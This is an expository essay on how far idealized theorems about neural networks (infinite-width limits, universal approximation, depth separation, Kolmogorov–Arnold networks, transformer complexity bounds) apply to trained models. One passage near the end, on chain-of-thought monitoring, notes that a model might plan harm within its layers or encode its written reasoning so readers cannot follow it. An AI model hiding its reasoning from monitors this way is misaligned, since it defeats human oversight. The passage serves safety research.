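# What idealized theorems about neural networks license empirically

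## What a theorem about a neural network asserts

Neural networks are the mathematical functions behind today's language models and image classifiers. Many theorems describe what they can represent, how they train and how they behave on new inputs. Few of these theorems concern a network that anyone has trained. Mathematicians prove them for networks with infinitely many units, for exact real-number arithmetic, for agents that always take the best possible action, or for the worst function in an enormous class. Engineers still use the results, as do alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Whether they are right to do so depends on details that a one-line summary of a theorem usually leaves out.

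### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and θ is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. There can be hundreds of billions of parameters. The function is a chain of layers, each made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed curve, the activation function. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

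Initialization is the random choice of starting weights, usually from a bell curve. From there, training lowers the loss L(θ), a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones on the training data. The basic method is gradient descent: compute the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and take a step the other way,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

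Every ingredient of this recipe is explicit, and researchers can record every weight at every step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the obstacle to theory is the complexity of the ingredients' interactions, which are nonlinear and very high-dimensional. Theorists therefore tend to prove theorems about systems simpler than the networks they care about.

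### The parts of a theorem

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, identifies each theory's mathematical object, its assumptions, and the phenomena that fall outside it. A single theorem needs a slightly finer division into the object it is about, the assumptions on that object, the quantifiers, and the conclusion. The quantifiers are the phrases "there exists", "for all" and "in the limit", which determine how many cases the theorem covers.

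A small theorem about gradient descent illustrates all four. It concerns a loss with one weight θ and constant curvature λ, L(θ) = ½λθ². The gradient is λθ, so each step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is below 2/η, that factor lies between −1 and 1, and θ shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If λ exceeds 2/η, θ crosses the minimum at every step and lands farther from it each time. With η = 0.1, the boundary is λ = 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, which magnifies the error more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

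The object here is a parabola. The assumption is that its curvature λ never changes, the quantifier is "for every starting point except zero", and the conclusion is that gradient descent diverges when λ exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. The curvature of a network's loss differs from one direction to another and changes as the weights move. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Jeremy Cohen and others trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, computing each gradient from the whole dataset. The sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction, rose to about 2/η, the parabola's threshold, and then hovered there, but training did not diverge. Later work traced the difference to the loss's third-order terms, which a parabola lacks. Once the weights begin to oscillate in a sharp direction, those terms push them towards regions of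 lower curvature.

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A deployed model performs billions of such sums in an order that depends on the hardware, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. This difference matters for certificates, which are computed radii around an input within which a prediction provably stays the same.

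A claim that holds "for all" environments must hold in the worst one. Robustness, for example, can be defined by a model's error in the worst environment where someone might use it. Zhao points out that a class of environments that is too large includes some with arbitrary labels, so no predictor can do well in the worst case. The resulting theorem is true for a reason unrelated to any actual hospital or city. A class that is too narrow may omit the change that matters in use.

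Another problem is that many results describe an exact optimum, such as the weights that minimize the loss or the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes a reward. Training stops after finitely many steps, at whatever weights gradient descent has reached. A result about the optimum applies to those weights only if someone also shows that near-optimal solutions share the property, which is not guaranteed.

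### Approximation and idealization

Infinite size needs the most care, because an infinite object can differ from every large finite one. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton distinguishes approximations from idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system. An idealization is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target system inexactly. For example, when a stone falls from rest through thin air, its speed v is at first very nearly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. As a claim about that stone, v = gt is an approximation. A second stone falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt holds exactly, is an idealization. Norton calls the step from an approximation to an idealization "promotion", and this step can fail.

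His example of failure is geometric. Take a sphere of radius 1 and stretch it along one axis until it reaches a distance a from the centre each way, keeping the radius at the middle equal to 1. The volume of this ellipsoid is 4πa/3, and for large a its surface area is very nearly π²a. The ratio of surface to volume therefore tends to

π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4, or about 2.36.

Meanwhile, the shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, which has 2π of surface area and π of volume per unit of length, a ratio of 2. The surface-to-volume ratio also approaches a limit, but that limit is different from the cylinder's ratio of 2.

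The gap arises because the ellipsoid tapers. However long it gets, it is noticeably thinner than the cylinder over much of its length. But the thinning happens at distances from the centre that grow with a, so the limit shape has no taper. An ellipsoid with a = 10 already has a ratio of 2.37, and someone who used the cylinder to learn about long ellipsoids would get the ratio wrong however long the ellipsoids were. Stretching the same sphere into a capsule, a cylinder with round end caps, gives a ratio of 2.01 when the cylindrical part has length 100, and the ratio tends to 2, the cylinder's ratio, as the capsule lengthens. Ellipsoids and capsules approach the same infinite cylinder, so the cylinder alone does not determine the ratio for a long finite shape.

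In one of Norton's stranger examples from physics, an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, violating energy conservation, although every finite chain conserves energy. He holds that where the finite and infinite systems conflict, the behavior of the finite ones takes precedence.

A neural network also has more than one infinite-width limit. A network of width 1,000 belongs to many sequences of growing networks, which differ in how fast the final layer's weights shrink as width increases. Simon and colleagues explain that if these weights shrink like one over the square root of the width, the limit is a network whose internal representations stay fixed during training, which is the setting of the neural tangent kernel. If they shrink like one over the width, the representations change during training. A theorem about "the" infinite-width network concerns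 one of these limits, and someone still has to show that it is the relevant one.

Much theoretical work rests on the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite versions of some infinite model, just as a simulation on a grid is a finite version of a continuous equation. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet proved it or even made it precise. In Norton's terms, the hypothesis is that promotion succeeds. They add that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if that benefit could not be obtained in any other way.

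Michael Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, disagrees with Norton's deflationary view of limits and argues that some limiting models are genuine explanations, not just aids to calculation. His example comes from population genetics. Chance variation in gene frequencies shrinks as a population grows from 10 to 1,000, and textbooks speak of an infinite population that has none. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because infinity divided by infinity is not a frequency. Strevens instead builds the limiting model from the sequence of finite models, without using an infinite population. This may well justify the geneticists' practice, but it requires just as much evidence about finite systems, because on this account the finite models determine everything in the limiting one.

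### Rates of convergence

Even a well-behaved limit may imply nothing about a network of a given size. Suppose each of n units contributes an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of these numbers tends to 0 as n grows. Its variance is n/n² = 1/n, so its typical distance from 0 is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units, about 0.03 for 1,000, and 0.01 for 10,000. Without this rate, the statement that the average tends to 0 is compatible with an error of 0.03 at n = 1,000, but also with no improvement until n reaches a trillion, because changing the first trillion terms of a sequence does not change its limit.

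Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a randomly initialized network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as its width grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normally distributed. In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) notes that a modern, more general form of the theorem doesn't estimate how far a network of finite width is from this limit. Celli then proves that, under suitable conditions, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width, with constants computable from the network's settings. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) had already obtained rates for Gaussian weights in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, and proved that their rate in the one-dimensional case is the best possible.

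Convergence rates differ greatly in how small a gap they guarantee at a given width n. A table in Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, lists rates from 1/n in some settings to n^(−1/8) and slower in others. Ignoring constants, 1/√n is 0.03 at width 1,000, while n^(−1/8) is 0.42 and falls to 0.03 only at a width of about a trillion. The comparison is rough because the results use different measures of distance and because a proved rate is an upper bound, so the true gap may be smaller.

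The number of inputs also matters. For polynomial activation functions, Wiederhold and colleagues show that a standard bound on the total error over N inputs scales as √(N/n). With width n = 1,000 and N = 50,000 training images, the bound is about 7, again before constants, which is too large to be useful. They recover 1/√n by measuring the error per input. Celli's general result lets depth grow with width, but only as fast as the cube root of the logarithm of the width, so increasing the width from one thousand to one million raises the allowed depth by about a quarter. All these bounds describe a network before its first training step.

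### What a theorem can license

A theorem licenses a conclusion if it justifies that conclusion about trained models. It may license five kinds of conclusion, which place different requirements on the theorem.

An existence theorem establishes that something is possible. Universal approximation theorems, for instance, show that a large enough network with suitable weights can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. Zhao stresses that such results concern only what a network can represent, so they don't guarantee that training by gradient descent will find those weights.

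An impossibility claim rules something out for every method of a certain kind. In Zhao's example, some inputs occur in use but never in training. Two tasks have opposite correct answers on these inputs and agree on all others. The training data are identical for both tasks, so any learner that sees only those data produces the same predictor for both. On each new input, that predictor is wrong for at least one task, so no such learner can guarantee low error on both. The theorem excludes only this guarantee, and a particular model may still do well on the new inputs if the real task has structure that carries over to them.

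A measurement could contradict a numerical prediction, such as the 2/η boundary. The prediction is therefore useful even when the theorem describes something other than the network being studied, provided that someone takes the measurement.

A guarantee is a conclusion about the deployed model that is valid as long as stated conditions hold. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a probability of at least, say, 90 per cent. This holds if the examples used for calibration and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning statistically interchangeable. Because this condition concerns the data rather than the network's internals, the guarantee can cover a model that nobody understands. For the same reason, a hospital that buys a new scanner may lose the guarantee even if its software stays the same.

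The least a theorem can license is a hypothesis to test. Most theorems about infinite networks license only that until someone supplies a convergence rate or an experiment. A good hypothesis can still save a great deal of blind search.

### Four questions for every case

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, ask what entitles physicists to draw conclusions about the world from models they know to be distorted. One answer is to show mathematically, with error terms, that the idealized model is close to a more realistic one. Another is a history of measurement in which successive refinements bring predictions closer to observations across varied settings, with the remaining gap serving as an error bound. A single match between prediction and observation gives little support on its own. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which put the electron on a definite orbit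 around a stationary nucleus, gave the Rydberg constant, which governs the spacing of hydrogen's spectral lines, correctly to three figures. Physicists adopted the model largely because of such successes, and a major reason they dropped it was that other discrepancies remained after every refinement.

The same standards, applied to a theorem that someone cites about a trained model, come to four questions.

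1. What is the object? A random network before training, an infinitely wide network and a loss of constant curvature are three different things, and none of them is a trained model.
2. Which assumptions fail for the trained model, and by how much? Exact arithmetic may be wrong only in the eighth digit. Constant curvature can be wrong enough to reverse the conclusion.
3. Is there a rate or an error bar? Without one, a limit theorem has no consequence for a network of width 1,000.
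4. Has anyone tested a prediction where it could have failed? An experiment on a network built to satisfy every assumption mainly checks the algebra. The sharpness measurements were a harder test, because the networks broke the parabola's assumptions and nothing in the set-up forced the curvature to level off at 2/η.

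## Universal approximation and the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

The best-known existence theorem about neural networks concerns a network with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between input and output. It computes

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where x is a list of d input numbers, σ is the activation function, m is the width, and the a's, w's and b's are the weights. In 1989 George Cybenko took σ to be a continuous sigmoid, a curve that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. He proved that for every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]^d and every tolerance ε > 0, some width and some weights bring F(x) within ε of f(x) at every point of the cube. This is the universal approximation theorem. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, note that Funahashi, and also Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, reached similar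 results in the same year by different routes. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues settled which continuous activation functions work: all except polynomials. The exception is easy to see, because adding up cubic polynomials only ever gives another polynomial of degree three or less, however many units contribute.

### The proof in one dimension, and its cost

Suppose f is a function on [0,1] whose slope is never steeper than C. We can divide the interval into m equal pieces and place a rectangular bump on each, as tall as f is at the left end of that piece. A unit that switches from 0 to 1 at a chosen point makes a step, and subtracting a later step from an earlier one makes a bump. Within each piece f changes by at most C/m, so the staircase formed by adding the bumps is never further than C/m from f. For C = 5 and a tolerance of 0.01, 500 pieces are enough. Neighbouring bumps share an edge,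 so this takes only 500 units. A steep sigmoid closely approximates a step except very near the jump, and the resulting error in the staircase is small there because neighbouring stairs have nearly the same height.

With d inputs, the same construction needs a bump on every cell of a grid. A spacing of 0.1 gives 10^d cells, which is 10^10 for ten inputs and 10^784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit. For functions with r derivatives, classical methods with N parameters have a worst-case error of about N^(−r/d), so smoothness helps little when d is much larger than r. With one derivative and ten inputs, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many parameters.

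Some results seem to avoid the curse of dimensionality. In 1993 Andrew Barron proved that for functions whose high frequencies are weak enough, the error of a network with one hidden layer of m units shrinks like 1/√m, where the exponent doesn't depend on the input dimension d. A formula with only three adjustable real numbers, made of two cosines and a rounding operation, can approximate any continuous function on [0,1] as closely as desired. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) explains both results by counting bits instead of parameters. Three exact real numbers can hold unlimited information, but three 32-bit numbers have only 2^96 settings and so can select at most 2^96 functions. Barron's rate is fast because his class contains fewer essentially different functions, so it takes fewer bits to single one out. Mao and Xu conclude that when bits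 are counted, no method fundamentally improves on the order of accuracy that classical approximation achieves.

The existence claim still holds under finite precision. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a version for networks that compute with rounded numbers, in which the network perfectly captures a rounded target function. The theorem's narrow scope is a more serious problem. It does not establish whether gradient descent finds the weights, it sets no limit on the network's size, and its proof uses the values of f everywhere, whereas a learner has only a finite sample. Polynomials are also universal approximators, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, so this property cannot explain why networks recognize photographs better than polynomials do.

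### Depth separation

Depth separation theorems do take size into account, by identifying functions that a small deep network can compute but a shallow one cannot approximate unless it is enormous. The standard example uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Two of these units can form a tent-shaped function, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second tent produces two peaks, because the first tent covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further tent doubles the number of peaks, so 20 layers of two units produce 524,288. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it needs 1,048,575 units to compute the same function exactly.

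Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) extended this from exact copies to approximations. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs by at least 1/64, averaged over the inputs, from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. At k = 10, the theorem rules out shallow networks with up to 1,024 units, but the deep network has 3,012. The deep network has fewer units than the shallow limit only from k = 13, where it has 4,402 layers. Zhao gives a version in which the depth grows like k², so the crossover happens at a smaller k.

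At k = 13, the target is essentially the tent map applied 2,201 times. Every 32-bit floating-point number between 0 and 1 is a whole multiple of 2^(−149), and each application halves that denominator without any rounding error. After 150 applications, the output is therefore exactly 0 for every such input. A copy of the deep network deployed in this format computes the constant zero, which needs no units.

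Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a separation that does not rely on such rapid oscillation. Their function depends, approximately, only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can compute it with a width of about d^(19/4). The first layer squares each coordinate, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function of that sum. With one hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially in d. Each unit in such a network varies along only one direction, so its high frequencies lie close to one line. The target's high frequencies spread over all directions, and covering them takes exponentially many lines.

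Critics such as Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, object that these targets are contrived. The objection has some force. Eldan and Shamir measure error under an input distribution that they built for the proof, and Telgarsky's sawtooth has slopes that double with every tent. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that depth's advantage on the sawtooth disappears if networks are measured by the size of their weights, in a suitable norm, instead of by the number of units. For L tents, that size is at least (2^L − 1)·2^L at any depth, or about a trillion for L = 20.

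### Whether training finds the efficient solution

A deep network could still owe its success to efficient representations of more natural functions, but only if gradient descent can find them. Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, tested this on two functions with known efficient solutions. They used parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1, and the Fourier transform, whose fast algorithm can be written as a deep network with on the order of n log n connections instead of n². They set the weights to a hand-coded exact solution, added random noise, and trained. Training recovered the solution when the noise was small. When the noise was as large as in a normal random start, training failed on parity and found no comparably sparse network for the Fourier transform, even though the Fourier experiments used the exact gradient, which is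 equivalent to unlimited data.

Gradient descent can provably fail to find a good network even when one exists. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies a classification task on the Cantor set, which is formed by repeatedly deleting the middle third of every interval. Points in the remaining intervals belong to one class and points in the gaps to the other. When all the gap points lie in the smallest gaps, a deep network can classify perfectly, while a shallow one does barely better than guessing. But a randomly initialized network is unlikely to have a bend inside any of the tiny intervals that matter. When it is linear across each of them, the gradient is almost zero and training stays at an error of about one half. Within this family, gradient descent therefore cannot learn the distributions that most need depth. The proof covers only this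 family and one kind of initialization, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz only conjecture that the pattern is general.

Their experiments on a two-dimensional version also found a case where depth helped. When they spread the gap points evenly over large and small gaps, five-layer networks trained on 50,000 examples reached almost zero error, and deeper networks beat shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as they moved the points towards the small gaps. Depth helped when a shallow network could already partly solve the task, which is probably closer to the situation with photographs or text.

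Theorists have since proved separations that include training. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) showed that gradient descent can efficiently train a network with two layers of sigmoids to tell whether a point lies inside a ball, while for some input distributions a single layer cannot do so efficiently to high accuracy. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a comparable result for networks whose depth grows. Both papers simplify training, the first by keeping the hidden layer fixed and the second by training one layer at a time. Their theorems are therefore stronger evidence for depth than Telgarsky's, but still not evidence about the usual way of training a network.

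### Counting linear regions

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, with bends at the borders. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and theorists have often cited this as a reason why deep networks work. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions a typical network has. They proved that, under conditions on its gradients and biases, the average number per unit of volume at random initialization is at most about

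(T × number of units)^n ÷ n!,

where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. For the whole input space, they argue less formally that T can be taken as 1.

Hanin and Rolnick then counted regions in a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, or 96 units in all. The formula predicts about 96 regions along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 on a plane. A general upper bound that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz use is 33³ = 35,937 along a line and 529³, about 148 million, on a plane. The counts began near the predictions and stayed within a small factor of them throughout training, even when Hanin and Rolnick replaced the correct labels with random ones, which a network can memorize only by fitting a very irregular function. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

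This is the harder kind of test because the theorem does not guarantee that its conditions still hold after training. The networks were small and fully connected, so the exact region counts may not carry over to modern language models. Still, the experiments undermine explanations based on the maximum number of linear regions. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) constrains the weights so that a network of depth d and width 4 starts with 2^d regions, but ordinary training does not produce exponentially many regions by itself. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help mainly by making optimization easier.

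### Trained networks against the approximation rates

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, compared the accuracy of trained ReLU networks with what is possible according to approximation theory. They also tested compressed sensing, which fits a polynomial with few nonzero coefficients to the same samples. One target was a very smooth function of eight variables, on which networks can in theory match the polynomials. Compressed sensing reached nearly eight correct digits, while no trained network got beyond three.

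Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because the standard 32-bit runs stopped training once the mean squared error on the samples fell to 5 × 10^(−7), a typical error of about 0.0007. But Adcock and Dexter also ran tests in 64-bit arithmetic with a far stricter threshold, and they report that even then it was typically impossible to get past four digits of accuracy. But on a less smooth function, the best networks were more accurate than compressed sensing, with about a fifth of its error of roughly 0.02. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane, compressed sensing failed to converge in two or more dimensions, while networks got up to two digits. A ReLU network with five nonzero weights can approximate that jump as closely as desired if one weight is very large, but the trained weights never grew that large.

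So the existence theorems were a poor guide to where networks would do well. Adcock and Dexter also proved a different kind of theorem, which shows that a particular architecture and training procedure together achieve the accuracy of compressed sensing. The network does this by imitating polynomials, so it loses the flexibility that made ordinary networks better on rough functions.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

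Andrey Kolmogorov, building on work by Vladimir Arnold, proved in 1957 that every continuous function on [0,1]^d has the exact form

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_q ψ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2d + 1, p runs from 1 to d, and every φ and ψ is a continuous function of one variable. Addition is the only operation that combines variables. Multiplication gives a simple example of how this can work, since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². What is surprising is that the same can be done for every continuous function, and with the same inner functions φ for all of them. Only the outer functions ψ depend on f.

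For ten variables, the theorem uses only 210 inner functions and 21 outer ones, compared with 10^10 cells, but this doesn't reduce the information needed to specify a function. There are 2^(10^10) functions that have either an upward or a downward bump in each cell, so singling one out takes 10^10 bits. The inner functions are the same for all of them, so the 21 outer functions must encode all of those bits and have to be extremely intricate.

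In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued that Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant to neural networks because its inner functions are too rough to be useful in a network that has to learn. Věra Kůrková responded in 1991 with *Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant*, pointing out that the roughness is needed only for exact equality. If an approximation is enough, sums of ordinary sigmoids can replace the inner and outer functions, which gives a network with two hidden layers.

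Kůrková was right that Kolmogorov's theorem can be used to show that networks can approximate any continuous function, but one hidden layer was already enough for that. Girosi and Poggio's objection still applies to network size, because approximating a very rough function of one variable takes a great many units.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024 Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, an architecture named after the theorem. An ordinary network has a fixed activation function in each unit and learns the connection weights. A KAN learns a curve for each connection, usually a spline (a chain of short polynomial pieces), and its units only add their inputs.

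A KAN only loosely resembles the theorem's formula. Kolmogorov's formula has two layers and 2d + 1 outer functions, while a KAN can have any depth and width. The formula's inner functions are fixed and generally not smooth, while a KAN's curves are smooth splines, all adjusted in training. Liu and colleagues proved that the error with cubic splines falls like 1/G⁴ as the number of pieces G grows, with no d in the exponent, but their proof assumes that the target is a composition of smooth one-variable functions arranged like the network. Many formulas in physics have that form, but the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not guarantee it for functions in general, because the one-variable functions it supplies are rough.

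Comparisons between KANs and ordinary networks depend heavily on what the experimenters hold equal. In *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a KAN learned to square numbers with a mean squared error of 0.17, against 0.89 for an ordinary network, and used under 1% of the arithmetic. This is weak evidence, partly because the amounts of arithmetic were so unequal. Squaring is also a function of one variable, which a single spline can fit directly, so the test doesn't exercise the formula for many variables.

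*KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (Runpeng Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of arithmetic. Ordinary networks generally did better on image, text and audio tasks, and KANs did better at fitting symbolic formulas. An ordinary network with spline activation functions caught up on the formulas, which suggests that the KANs' advantage came from the splines rather than the theorem's structure.

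*Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that a later variant matches the accuracy of an ordinary network with up to six times less arithmetic, on a target with 32 inputs. The variant's building blocks are functions of several variables, which takes it further from the theorem. The paper also suggests that KANs are hard to train when the spline grid is very fine, even though the accuracy guarantee requires finer grids. As of May 2026, Mukherjee and Talukdar still considered it an open question which kind of network is more efficient. The theorem helped practice by suggesting an architecture worth trying, but it gave no assurance that the architecture would work.

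### What a possibility theorem licenses

Critics of early neural networks correctly objected that they could not represent some simple functions. A single threshold unit cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1", because no straight line separates the inputs that satisfy this condition from those that don't. Adding one hidden layer solves this problem, and universal approximation theorems answer every such objection for continuous functions, provided the width is unlimited. The objection can still apply to an architecture of fixed size, as in the proofs that transformers cannot compute certain functions.

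The same generality makes the theorem useless for forecasting. Networks can approximate a policy that follows its developers' intentions everywhere, or one that follows them only on the training inputs. An alignment researcher can cite universal approximation against the claim that either policy is impossible to represent, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Predicting which one training produces requires a theorem that includes the training procedure among its assumptions, like Safran and Lee's, or measurements of trained networks, like Hanin and Rolnick's.

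## Proofs about what language models cannot do

Universal approximation theorems allow networks of any size. A language model has a fixed size but reads text of varying length, so different theorems apply. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer begins with attention, which computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each token. Attention scores each pair of tokens by the dot product q·k of one token's query and the other's key. It then raises e to the power of each score, scales the results to add up to 1 for each query, and uses them as weights in an average of the values. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. After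 the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats the procedure.

### One architecture, opposite verdicts

In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can. In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell at a time on an endless tape. Each output of the transformer records the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To work out the next step, the transformer uses attention to average all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position. It then looks up the last step at which the machine was in that position, because whatever the machine wrote then is still in the cell. After t steps, two positions may differ by only 1/t in this average,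 so the transformer needs more and more digits as the computation goes on. The theorem therefore assumes exact fractions of any length and unlimited steps, which deployed models don't have, though laptops don't have them either.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal reached a much more restrictive conclusion in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They let the digits of precision grow only logarithmically with the input length n, and required the model to answer without intermediate text. They proved that every problem such a transformer can solve belongs to TC0, the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. A few layers of these gates can add n numbers of that precision, or multiply or divide two of them, however large n is. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a block of fixed depth.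 Since the number of transformer layers is also fixed, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

Fixed depth is a handicap on problems that seem to require sequential steps. One example is to read descriptions of n shuffles of five cups and say where every cup ends up. In 1989 David Barrington proved that this problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like log n. "Complete" means here that if fixed-depth threshold circuits (TC0) could solve this problem, they could solve everything in NC1. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, every transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied gives a wrong answer for some list of shuffles.

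The claim that a transformer cannot track five cups still rests on a conjecture, because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) describes a chain of complexity classes that starts with TC0 and continues with logarithmic space, the problems solvable with very little memory. Theorists conjecture that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but have proved none of these steps. NC1 lies between TC0 and logarithmic space, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled the first step. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) also treats the separation of TC0 from NC1 as not yet proved. Both papers date from November 2026, after AI systems had settled several other old questions in the field.

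Even with a proof, we would not know the length at which a given transformer fails. Combining shuffles in pairs reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can represent this kind of shortcut with a depth that grows like the logarithm of the length. If each layer performed one round, 40 layers could handle about a trillion shuffles, far more than any current model can take as input.

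Only experiments can show whether training finds the shortcut. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, trained small models to combine shuffles of five objects. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, but a recurrent network, which updates a memory after every token, needed only one layer. The sequences were short, so the obstacle can matter well before sequences reach astronomical lengths, at least for small models.

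*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou, 2024) proves one limit without relying on a conjecture. It considers questions such as "Who is the mother of Ann's father?" about a text that lists n fathers and n mothers. A single attention layer has to condense the list of mothers before it has identified Ann's father, and a complete list takes n log₂ n bits. Each of the layer's H heads computes its own weighted average, which condenses the list into d coordinates and one total weight. With p bits per number, the heads together retain H(d + 1)p bits. If this is smaller than n log₂ n, the layer must answer some questions wrongly. For 96 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, this happens once n passes about 14,400.

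That impossibility theorem is unusually concrete, but it applies only to models with one layer. A two-layer model can find the father in the first layer and his mother in the second. Later that year, Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the result to any fixed number of layers, but for longer chains of lookups and with a much weaker bound on size.

### What intermediate text adds

A model that may write before it answers can simply note the arrangement of the cups after each shuffle. Each new note depends only on the previous one and the next shuffle, which is a lookup that a network of fixed depth can do. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), after slightly modifying how the transformer normalizes its vectors. The verdict on the architecture depends almost entirely on how much precision and how much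 text the theorem allows:

| Precision | Intermediate text, for input length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything a computer can (Pérez and colleagues) |
| About log n bits | None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n bits | About log n tokens | Slightly more than with none |
| About log n bits | About n tokens | At least every yes-or-no problem that a fixed, finite memory can solve in one pass |
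| About log n bits | Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Experiments are consistent with the direction of these results. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to compose permutations, square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits. Letting the models write out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

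*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use its written reasoning as working memory, which gives people a chance to read it and notice bad intentions. The theorems support the existence of such tasks, provided TC0 is smaller than NC1. But they give no reason to think that planning something harmful is one of them, since a plan with a few dozen dependent steps may fit within the layers of a large model. They also don't require the text to be readable, because any code the model can decode later would serve equally well as memory. The theorems therefore license only a hypothesis about monitoring, to be tested on each new model.

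### Attention's running time and a refuted hypothesis

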